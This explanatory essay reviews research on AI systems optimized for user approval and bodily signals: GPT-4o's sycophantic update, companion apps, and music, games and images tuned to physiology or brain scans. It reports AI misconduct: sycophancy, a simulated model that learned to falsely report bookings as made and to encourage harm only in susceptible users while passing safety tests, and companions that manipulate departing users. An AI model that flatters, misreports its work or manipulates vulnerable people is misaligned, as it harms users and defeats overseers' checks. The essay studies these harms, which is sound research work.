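OpenAI's tests had not stopped the release. The model generally did well on the offline tests, which score a model on prepared questions, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In the A/B tests, users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

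Accounts of that warning differ. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Either way, OpenAI chose to rely on favorable numbers over a judgment it could not quantify.

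Users complained as soon as the update came out. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version, from March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as sycophantic, but OpenAI kept the March one to preserve its gains in math, science and coding.

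This is good evidence that a company can raise approval and return visits among real users while making its product worse by its own standards. It is weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still finds the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company could keep that benefit by training on disapproval alone, although users may also disapprove of unwelcome truths.

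OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over bad behavior even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2025 it introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, but groups that small a share of users would barely change the averages in an A/B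 test.

### Manipulating only the users it works on

Training on approval may concentrate harm on a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), about six months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

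In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the problem, so the model learned to report bookings it had not made. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and approved of replies that supported it. The model began encouraging such desires within a few rounds of training.

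Most real people would not reward a therapist for that. The researchers therefore made only 2 percent of the simulated users susceptible, and gave those users background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful replies, while the rest approve only of responsible ones. A model that is responsible with everyone gets 98 percent approval, and one that is harmful with everyone gets 2 percent. To reach 100 percent, a model must distinguish between the two groups and be harmful only with susceptible users. This behavior is hard to catch by sampling, because someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

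Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. It improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have misled a developer into thinking the problem was solved. These tests were poor at detecting the manipulation anyway. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on sycophancy and toxicity.

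The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned the subtler tactic of talking users out of their plans, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

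Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers let the model reason privately before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The study's main weakness is that Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward. It shows what training can produce if susceptible users exist, not how many there are or how they would rate a real chatbot. They point to a user study by Wen and colleagues, which involved real people but lower stakes. That study found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead the people who judge its answers to factual and coding questions.

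Later evidence fits parts of this account. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* cites research in which models agreed more with users they had more information about. CFG also argues that susceptibility is a matter of degree, since bereavement, isolation or a crisis can make almost anyone more dependent on a chatbot. If so, a model would only need to identify moments when a particular user is easier to influence, rather than a fixed group of vulnerable people. But the finding that models agree more with users they have information about does not show that they manipulate only those who reward manipulation.

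### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so longer use can bring in more revenue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these chatbots write when a user tries to leave. Across three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in between 11 and 23 percent of them, and in some sets they did so in more than half of the longest conversations.

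The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two coders judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to prolong the conversation. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental well-being and had no manipulative replies. The study's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five, and including Flourish lowers it to 31 percent.

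In a second study, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion built by the researchers. They then had to send a goodbye, and the companion answered with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the results.

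| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user or forbids leaving | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
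| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Another 3 percent of the manipulative replies in the audit ignored the goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, apparently because some replies used two tactics.

The hint that the companion wanted to say one more thing worked best. People who received it sent about 16 times as many messages as those who got a neutral farewell, and they stayed 82 seconds longer. That is little extra time for one conversation, but an app could use the hint on millions of people every day.

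Participants rated how they had felt right after the companion's reply, and the researchers tested which feelings accounted for the extra use. Curiosity accounted for it after the hint. Anger accounted for extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not for extra time, probably because people wrote a quick retort and left. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt had no measurable role, which is unsurprising because participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. This kind of analysis relies on people's own reports and cannot firmly establish causes.

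In about 75 percent of the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent they responded politely. One participant, after the companion had grabbed at them, told it they might be free after eight that evening. Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people who were still trying to leave. However, the experiment had told them when to say goodbye, so they may not have wanted to leave as much as a real user would.

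In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on an emotional bond. The hint did not make people more inclined to quit the app, whereas the needy and coercive replies did. A company that tested all five replies for both extra use and lost customers would therefore choose the hint, much as it would choose a mild dark pattern over an aggressive one.

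The audit does not show that any app learned these replies through optimization. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they came from training, developers' instructions or some side effect of fine-tuning. Character.ai also offers millions of characters created by users, some of whom may have wanted a jealous boyfriend. A companion could have learned clingy responses to goodbyes from romantic fiction without anyone rewarding it for longer conversations. To test for optimization, researchers would need to compare the same companion before and after it was trained to increase engagement.

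### Effects on judgment, loneliness and dependence

Flattery can change how people judge their own behavior. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower. In another experiment, 804 people read an invented dilemma and a single reply, and the effects were larger, at 2.1 and 1.3 points. The researchers did not check whether participants later apologized.

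Part of the difference may come from the comparison. In the experiment with invented dilemmas, the other reply reflected the Reddit verdict that the person was in the wrong, so the gap could include the effect of criticism as well as flattery. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues compared their flattering chatbot with a neutral one. In a single conversation about a conflict, tested with 1,099 people, the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that a neutral chatbot might not help people see the other side much more than a flattering one does.

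Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the best test of longer use. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the flattering chatbot were more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70).

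Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had labeled the second measure exploratory. People with the flatterer spent no less time with others than the neutral group, felt no less understood by them, and showed no loss of intellectual humility. The researchers argue that satisfaction fell because the flatterer came close to matching the people in participants' lives. Participants still felt more understood by other people than by the flatterer, even though it was available at any hour and had no problems of its own to discuss. But the gap was only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot.

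The chatbots in both research projects were instructed to flatter. A model trained for months on each user's reactions might have stronger effects, or it might learn that many people prefer some disagreement.

Other trials have found less. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week randomized study of 981 people by Fang and colleagues, part of a collaboration between OpenAI and MIT. The type of chatbot use that participants were assigned made no significant difference. Those who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot. A trial that randomly limited how long people could use it would help settle whether heavier use causes loneliness and dependence.

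Companions can also help. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. One of their data sets comes from people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The relief from loneliness may be real even if a companion that flatters or clings makes human company slightly less satisfying over time. The harm would then depend less on whether people use companions than on what developers reward the companions for.

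### OpenAI's policy on time spent

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether people have done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT often means the product worked. It also announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither plainly ends the conversation.

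In January 2026, OpenAI repeated the policy more firmly when it announced plans to test advertising. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also promises there that ads will not influence answers. Advertising still gives the company a new financial reason to want more conversations, since each one is another chance to show an ad.

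There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI keeps to this policy. The available evidence concerns return visits, which OpenAI openly tracks as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

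This goal doesn't break the promise about time spent, and OpenAI could meet it by attracting new customers. But return visits are still a measure of engagement, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o had done well on that measure. A chatbot could keep every conversation short and still learn to make people feel they need to come back the next day. In court, Instagram's top data scientist drew a similar distinction between visits and total time.

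## Music, games and erotic images steered by signals from the body

An earphone or wristband can pick up a reaction that the user never reports and may not notice, whereas chatbot developers depend on what users do or say. In 1965 the composer Alvin Lucier was already using brain waves to play percussion instruments, as Ehrlich, Agres and colleagues (2019) recount in *A closed-loop, music-based brain-computer interface for emotion mediation*. Most systems since then have selected or adjusted existing material. Of the 21 studies of algorithmically personalized or generated music that Jin (2026) reviewed in *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions*, only three definitely used a model trained to compose.

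### Chills and dopamine

Music sometimes gives people chills, meaning goosebumps or a shiver down the spine that comes with intense pleasure. Chills suit a closed loop because people can report them by pressing a key, and because skin conductance and heart rate rise and the pupils widen during them.

Dopamine seems to contribute to this pleasure. *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2019) reports a double-blind trial in which each participant took levodopa (which the body turns into dopamine), risperidone (which blocks dopamine's action) and a placebo in separate sessions. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased participants' pleasure in music and their motivation to hear it, while risperidone reduced both.

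This result fits poorly with the theory that dopamine drives wanting but not liking. ICREA, a Catalan research institution that employs one of the researchers, suggests that dopamine may play a different or additional role in abstract pleasures such as music. Alternatively, people who want to hear more of a song may also rate it as more pleasant.

The drug studies also give a reason to distrust skin conductance as a way to score music. *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* (Kondoh, Etani and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had more chills and pleasure on a drug that mimics dopamine than on one that blocks it, but their skin conductance did not differ significantly. An opioid drug raised skin conductance without changing how many chills people reported.

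### Choosing songs by brain waves

Kondoh and colleagues tried to give listeners more chills by using earphones that record EEG from the ear canals. Their system selects existing songs. Each of 24 participants first listened to 90-second excerpts from three songs that usually gave them chills and three that another participant had chosen. The researchers used these recordings to build two models for each person, one that predicted pleasure from a song's sound and one that estimated it from the EEG.

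The system then ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts and made four playlists for each person, two with songs from the top of the ranking and two with songs from the bottom. For one playlist of each pair, the system updated the ranking after each song using the EEG. The table gives the averages for the 20 people in the final analysis. Chills are totals for six songs, and participants rated pleasure from 0 to 100.

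| Playlist | Chills | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to raise pleasure, with EEG | 10.5 | 69 |
| Meant to raise pleasure, without EEG | 9.5 | 60 |
| Meant to lower pleasure, without EEG | 6.3 | 51 |
| Meant to lower pleasure, with EEG | 4.9 | 49 |

With EEG, the playlist meant to raise pleasure produced about twice as many chills as the one meant to lower it, a clearly significant difference. But this is weak evidence of what the EEG added, because the second playlist was full of songs the system expected the person to dislike. The fair comparison is between the top two rows, where neither difference was significant. The gain in pleasure, calculated from the test statistic, was about 0.34 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 22 points, so EEG may help a good deal or not at all.

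Kondoh and colleagues are more confident. They point out that EEG-estimated pleasure was higher for the playlist chosen using EEG than for the one based on sound alone. But the same EEG model had guided the choice of songs, so the playlist was partly bound to score high on it. Jin makes this objection to a similar study, in which a system chose nostalgic songs by EEG and then used the same EEG model to measure nostalgia.

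The EEG model may have measured familiarity rather than pleasure, because it was trained to distinguish a person's own favorites from someone else's. It classified 73.6 percent of test recordings correctly, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers cut the EEG into overlapping four-second windows and split them at random between training and testing, so parts of the same signal could appear in both. The researchers declared that they work for VIE, the company that makes the earphones.

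The three songs participants had brought along produced 20.7 chills on average, about twice as many as six songs from the best playlist. Participants had chosen these songs because they gave them chills, and the excerpts included the best moments, so they were hard to beat. Still, a system that produces more chills than disliked songs do is far from outperforming listeners who choose their own music.

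### Generating music from bodily signals

Ehrlich and colleagues built an early system that generates new music in a feedback loop with the listener. A headset with 14 electrodes estimates whether the listener's mood is closer to happy or sad, and a set of rules turns the estimate into tempo, loudness, pitch and harmony. In a pilot with five people, participants learned to change the music by recalling emotional memories. The listeners therefore mainly controlled the music, which is the opposite of being manipulated by it.

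A newer system aims to change the listener. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, estimate from EEG how pleasant and how activated a person feels. A language model plans suitable music, and a generator produces ten seconds of it. The system then measures the listener again and sets the next target with

$$\text{next target} = \text{current state} + \alpha\,(\text{desired state} - \text{current state})$$

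If the listener's pleasantness score is 0.3, the desired score is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the next clip's target is 0.5. Small steps keep the music from turning cheerful too abruptly for someone who feels miserable.

In a pilot in which every participant tried every version, the EEG estimate of pleasantness rose by 0.22 with the full system, 0.18 with a playlist chosen by people, and 0.10 with music generated from a text description alone. The full system's lead over the playlist was about 0.6 standard deviations. Listeners also rated its music slightly more helpful than the playlist (4.18 against 4.01 out of 5) but less natural.

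This is the most direct evidence that a generator tuned to the body might beat existing music, but it is weak. The paper does not give the number of participants, and it again used the EEG estimate both to steer the music and to judge the result. The EEG model classified pleasantness correctly 77 percent of the time on recordings from people it had not trained on.

Cheaper equipment has produced weaker results. *A Minimalist Brain-Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification* (2026) describes a loop that generates music from two electrodes on the forehead, and concludes that its data do not support a claim of successful emotion decoding. *BREATH* (2025) uses radar instead of electrodes to read heart rate and breathing from a distance, and generates calmer or faster music to match. Its evaluation consisted of case studies, an analysis of how well the controls worked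 and feedback from expert users, rather than a large benchmark.

Even accurate bodily measurements might not match what listeners feel. Petrova (2025), in *Scientists discover our bodies react differently to AI-generated music*, describes an experiment that set AI-generated and human-composed music to videos. The AI music could evoke similar feelings, but it produced different bodily responses linked to attention and arousal. A system optimized for those responses would score the two kinds of music differently even when listeners felt much the same about both.

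### Games that respond to fear

Games are easier to adapt than songs, because a designer can add another monster at any moment. In *Left 4 Dead 2*, a zombie shooter from the American company Valve, a program called the Director controls when enemies attack and where players find weapons and medical supplies. It normally estimates how agitated the players are from what has happened to them in the game, but Valve tested a version that used their skin conductance instead. The Director selects and arranges material that designers have already made and does not generate new material.

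In the presentation *Biofeedback in Gameplay*, Valve psychologist Ambinder (2011) reports that players in his tests enjoyed a game more when it used measurements of their arousal. This version raised the challenge during lulls, according to MCV's *Mike Ambinder outlines the extraordinary potential of biometric feedback*. PC Gamer's *Watch Valve demonstrate tech to control Portal 2 with your eyes* reports that players found it twice as enjoyable.

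"Twice as enjoyable" would be an enormous effect, such as a rise from 4 to 8 on the nine-point scale in Valve's questionnaire. Ambinder's slides give neither the size of the effect nor the number of players, but they do show that seven measures of skin conductance had correlations of between −0.10 and 0.07 with players' reported excitement. If the signal barely tracked excitement, players may have enjoyed the novelty of the sensor or a different rhythm of attacks. Valve could have checked by secretly giving some players a Director that ran on someone else's skin conductance.

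In a second experiment, Valve showed how a feedback loop can run out of control. Players of *Alien Swarm* had to kill 100 enemies in 240 seconds, but the clock sped up when their skin conductance rose. The faster clock made them more agitated, which sped it up further. Suppose each unit of arousal leads the game to add another half unit. An initial increase of one unit then grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 units. If the game adds 0.9 units for each unit, the total is 10. At 1 or above, arousal rises until the player's body or the game reaches its limit. Valve reduced the problem by making the signal decay over time.

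The horror game *Nevermind* (2015) uses this kind of feedback on purpose. According to *Psychophysiology in games* (2016), it becomes harder as the player's stress rises, so the player has to calm down to make it easier. *The Journey of Wild Divine* (2001) uses pulse and skin conductance to teach relaxation. Both games adapt existing content. There seems to be no good public evidence on whether players prefer *Nevermind* with the sensor on. Strong sales would not show that they do, since people can play a horror game for its story.

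### Responses to AI-generated erotic images

A generator could target sexual arousal, which is strong and shows in the body, though people's responses depend partly on whether they think the person in the picture exists. In *Real is the new sexy*, Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2024) showed people 60 photographs of models in underwear or swimsuits. All were real, but the researchers said that some were AI-generated.

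In the first experiment, 57 people rated how real each picture looked and how sexually arousing they found it. Pictures that seemed more real received higher arousal ratings (d = 0.34, where d is the effect size in standard deviations). This may have been because arousing pictures seem more real, so in the second experiment the researchers labeled half the pictures as photographs and half as AI-generated, and switched the labels for different participants. The 108 participants reported more arousal when they believed a picture was a photograph (d = 0.43). The difference was only about 0.2 points on the six-point scale, so the AI label weakened the response but did not remove it.

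*Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women* seems to support the opposite conclusion. In this survey of 649 Czech adults attracted to women, Zakreski, Marečková and colleagues (2026) found that participants rated AI-generated nudes as less realistic than photographs but more sexually attractive and more pleasant. Average pleasantness was about 4.0 out of 5 for the AI images and 3.5 for the photographs.

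Both results can be true if a generator makes more attractive pictures and an AI label reduces their appeal. The advantage of the AI images may also come partly from how the researchers chose them. The researchers used only five pictures of each kind. They generated three candidates for each AI picture and kept the best, a small case of best-of-n sampling, but chose the photographs for their resemblance to computer-made figures. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI images would beat the most attractive photographs available.

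Neither study measured bodily responses or tuned images to anyone's reactions. This research found no product that tunes content to measured sexual response, but that is weak evidence that none exists. PsyPost's *AI-generated pornography opens new doors and raises new questions* describes a study of AI pornography sites, where users can customize what they see and often like or share other people's creations. The study covered only freely accessible features of English-language sites. Such a site could already use likes and repeat requests to gauge reactions, so it would have little need for a sensor.

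### Too much arousal, and too much of the same

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued in the 1970s that people enjoy moderate arousal most. A very simple tune bores them and a very complicated one overwhelms them, so pleasure plotted against arousal forms an inverted U. In an invented example where pleasure equals 10a − a² and arousal a runs from 0 to 10, pleasure peaks at 25 when arousal is 5, then falls to 16 when arousal is 8, the same as at 2. A loop that always raises arousal would reduce pleasure after the midpoint, and users might leave.

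This protects people only from badly designed loops, because a company can ask for ratings, find each user's peak and stop there. Valve was already looking for what Ambinder called "optimal arousal patterns". The curve is also uncertain. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* describes a common V-shaped model in which both very pleasant and very unpleasant experiences are arousing, and notes that the relation varies with the person, their musical expertise and the situation. The inverted U also concerns pleasure, and someone who plays a slot machine to escape her worries may keep playing long after she has stopped enjoying it.

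Habituation, the fading of a response to something repeated, is a second limit. *RadioMe* describes a home radio that was supposed to switch to a personal playlist when the listener's heart rate indicated stress. The software could not be calibrated and started the music at random, and people found the frequently repeated songs monotonous. Dolan (2025), in *Are frequent porn users more sensitive to sexual cues?*, reports that frequent users of pornography showed weaker bodily arousal in response to cues that sexual content was coming, though they still found erotic images pleasant. Habituation may explain the weaker arousal, or people with weaker responses may watch more pornography.

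A generator could keep producing new material. *Beyond traditional stimuli* recommends AI images to emotion researchers partly because new pictures can counter habituation. Jin suggests endless variety as one reason generated music might outperform recordings, but this is a hypothesis, and few of the reviewed studies lasted long enough to test it. A listener who tires of one sad piano piece may welcome another, but after 200 she may be tired of sad piano music in general. A useful experiment would run for months and compare newly generated songs with an ordinary streaming catalog, which already contains more music than anyone can hear.

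### Noise, personal differences and the sensor

Body sensors are noisy, but averaging repeated measurements reduces random error. If a single heart-rate reading has a random error of 10 beats per minute, the average of 100 independent readings has an error of about 1. A watch can collect those readings over weeks, while most laboratory studies have an hour or two. Averaging does not remove a consistent error, though. If someone always listens to the same song while climbing the stairs, her watch will keep attributing the climb's effect on her heart rate to the song.

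People also differ in what moves them and how strongly their bodies respond. A system can measure each person against her own baseline and build a separate model for her, as Kondoh and colleagues did from only six songs. They also looked for traits that predict who benefits most, and found that people with more musical training gained more from the EEG playlist, while those who thought they sang well gained less. But they tested ten traits in about 17 people, so these patterns could easily be due to chance.

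Sensors are becoming less of an obstacle. Valve's skin-conductance device cost about $10 to make in 2011. *EE-Motion* (Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues, 2026) connects a consumer EEG headband to an ordinary web browser and uses it to recommend existing songs, without an account or a listening history. With radar, the listener doesn't have to wear anything.

Cheap sensors would make these loops possible on a large scale, but not necessarily worthwhile. A streaming service already records which songs every user skips, at no extra cost, and bodily signals would have to improve on that data to justify a sensor. The closest test, Kondoh and colleagues' comparison of playlists with and without EEG, was inconclusive. For now, a company that wanted to hold people's attention would probably do better with clicks than with bodily signals.

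### Pain, anxiety and rehabilitation

The same loop can help people. Leslie and Ghandeharioun (2019), in *Engineering Music to Slow Breathing and Invite Relaxed Physiology*, raised and lowered the loudness of music in a slow rhythm while people worked on a demanding task. One version used a rhythm at 75 percent of the person's usual breathing rate, so someone who took 16 breaths a minute heard 12 swells. Another followed the person's breathing in real time. Breathing slowed, and skin conductance and heart rate fell, although participants were not concentrating on the music. Because listeners don't have to concentrate, the method could calm a nervous office worker while she works, but someone could just as easily use it to influence her without her noticing.

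*AI-driven music intervention based on five-tone theory for anxiety* describes a system that generates music for anxious students. Every 30 seconds it checks heart-rate variability and skin conductance from a wristband, and it slows and simplifies the music when arousal rises. The study compared 40 students before and after listening but had no control group, so its results cannot separate the effect of adjusting the music to the body's signals from the effect of sitting quietly with pleasant music.

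Jin's review covers other uses, including music for pain during orthodontic treatment, songs whose beat follows a runner's footsteps, and overnight playlists for children with epilepsy. The median study had 22 participants. Eight of the 21 studies included a comparison that could separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of music in general, and all eight favored the algorithm. These results are encouraging, but no study blinded participants or measured their expectations, and no other team has replicated any specific finding. Jin rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome.

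The evidence for ordinary music is stronger. Jin cites trials in which a steady beat improved walking after a stroke and daily listening improved memory. *A scoping review of music-based pain treatment mechanism research* includes a randomized trial that compared music with silence in 148 adults undergoing a bladder test. These trials tested only music, so they cannot show that patients also need a wristband and a music generator.

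Treatment differs from exploitation mainly in who chooses the target and how the developer judges success. A runner who asks for music at 170 steps a minute can tell whether she got it, and the developer has no reason to push her to 190. If a game kept players agitated because agitated players buy more, the company would have chosen the target and would profit from keeping players from the state they wanted. The technical difference can be as small as reversing one rule, so that the music speeds up rather than slows down when arousal rises.

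A system designed to help can still act against a listener's wishes. *Algorithmically curated music listening and academic stress recovery in university students* notes that young adults sometimes use music to prolong or deepen a feeling that matters to them, rather than to calm down. If a woman plays sad songs after a funeral and her earphones switch to something soothing, her pulse may fall as the developer intended, but the system has overridden what she wanted. A developer could avoid this by asking her what she wants before the music starts, letting her turn the adjustment off and checking afterwards whether it helped.

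## Images and video tuned to brain responses

Heart rate and skin conductance show that something has excited a person, but not which parts of her brain responded. An fMRI scanner can show that, and some areas are known to respond more to one kind of object than to others, as the fusiform face area does to faces. A generator can therefore be tuned to activate a particular brain area rather than just to raise the pulse. Testing 10,000 pictures on a person in a scanner is impractical, so most researchers tune images to predicted brain activity and, at best, check a few of them on people afterwards.

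### How encoding models work

An encoding model predicts the brain's response to an image, a sound or a text. To build one for images, researchers need scans of people looking at a great many pictures. Much of this work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. A vision model that someone has already trained for another purpose converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. The researchers then look for a formula that turns the features into the recorded response. The simplest kind is a weighted sum:

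$$\hat{y}_v = b_v + w_{v,1} f_1 + w_{v,2} f_2 + \dots$$

Here ŷ is the predicted response of one voxel v, a small cube of brain tissue, and each f is a feature of the picture. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b separately for each voxel. If one feature measures how face-like a picture is, a voxel in the fusiform face area should have a large weight for that feature.

Adeli, Sun and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, tested several such models on photographs held back from training. The brain responds somewhat differently each time a person sees the same photograph, so they measured accuracy as a share of the variation that a model could predict in principle. The weighted sum explained 37 to 56 percent of it in four people. A more flexible model, which lets each brain area draw on whichever part of the picture matters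 to it, explained 42 to 60 percent, and 34 to 45 percent when trained on only 550 photographs. Showing 550 photographs three times each takes just under two hours at that dataset's pace, so a research laboratory, but not an app, could model a particular person's visual responses.

To find the picture that should excite a brain area most, a system searches the generator's internal space for the description q that gives

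$$\max_q \; \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{v \in R} \hat{y}_v(q)$$

where R is the set of voxels in the area and |R| is their number. Because the encoding model consists of ordinary arithmetic, software can calculate how a tiny change to each number in q would alter the predicted response. The system nudges all the numbers in the most promising direction, recalculates, and repeats this a few hundred times. The generator then turns the final q into a picture. Minimizing instead of maximizing gives a picture that should quiet the area, and a designer can also raise one area while lowering another.

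Researchers can score the finished pictures with a second encoding model, not used in the search, to check that the search has not merely exploited the first model's mistakes. This check is weaker if both models were trained on the same eight people's scans, because they may share mistakes.

### From monkeys to personal models

Neuroscientists first tuned images to brain responses in monkeys, whose neurons they could record through implanted electrodes. In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues used a neural network to design images that controlled the firing of neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area. The same year, Ponce and colleagues ran a closed loop in which the neurons' firing steered an image generator.

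Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, tested the method on people. Six participants viewed 480 pictures in a scanner. The researchers targeted three brain areas, which respond to faces, bodies and words. For each area, they showed 40 photographs and 40 generated images with the highest predicted responses, and the same number of each with average predicted responses. They predicted these responses by averaging the models of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

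The high-scoring images drew stronger responses than the average ones in all three areas. But the generated images did no better than the best photographs in the face and body areas. They did worse in the word area, probably because the generator could not produce readable text. It produced bottles and speedometers with illegible lettering, while the photographs included legible road signs.

Gu and colleagues then used each participant's scans to build a personal model by adjusting the weight of each of the eight original models. In a second session, participants saw images made for their own model, for the other participants, and for the group. All the images targeted the first part of the fusiform face area. Images made for a person's own model drew significantly stronger responses than images made for other people in three face areas further along the visual pathway, by 0.11 to 0.18 on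 the study's normalized scale. The difference in the targeted area was not significant (p = 0.44). Choosing photographs to suit each person's model gave no advantage in any of the three areas where the made images had one.

Personalization therefore worked, but not in the area the researchers had targeted. They suggest that people respond similarly to the basic layout of a face and differ more in the later areas, which help to recognize individuals. The personal models were also trained on only about 2 percent as much data as the original ones. More data might help, since the images raised activity most in the people and areas that the group model predicted best.

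One finding resembles a superstimulus effect. In the last face area on the pathway, near the front of the temporal lobe, generated images produced stronger responses than the best photographs in both sessions. However, Gu and colleagues had not designed the images for this area, and it was one of many they compared. In the second part of the fusiform face area, photographs chosen for a person's own model produced stronger responses than images generated for that model. They also think the synthetic faces, some of which did not look entirely natural, may have demanded more attention because they were unfamiliar.

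### NeuroVolve and the amygdala

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, describes a system tested on the amygdala, a structure deep in each half of the brain. The amygdala takes part in emotional responses and has a role in anxiety and depression, and it is not mainly a visual area.

NeuroVolve describes a picture with 16 lists of 768 numbers each. It searches for numbers that raise the predicted brain response and runs the image generator only when a picture is needed, which saves computation. For visual areas, the results match what neuroscientists already knew. Raising the predicted response in the face area produces faces, and also lowering it in an area that responds to places removes the background.

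The system also seems to capture individual differences in what the visual cortex responds to. The researchers started it from the same 1,000 photographs for each of the eight people in the dataset. The 50 top-scoring images for one person resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. For example, one person's face images featured young children, while another's showed groups of adults. The researchers did not scan the eight people again to check these predicted differences.

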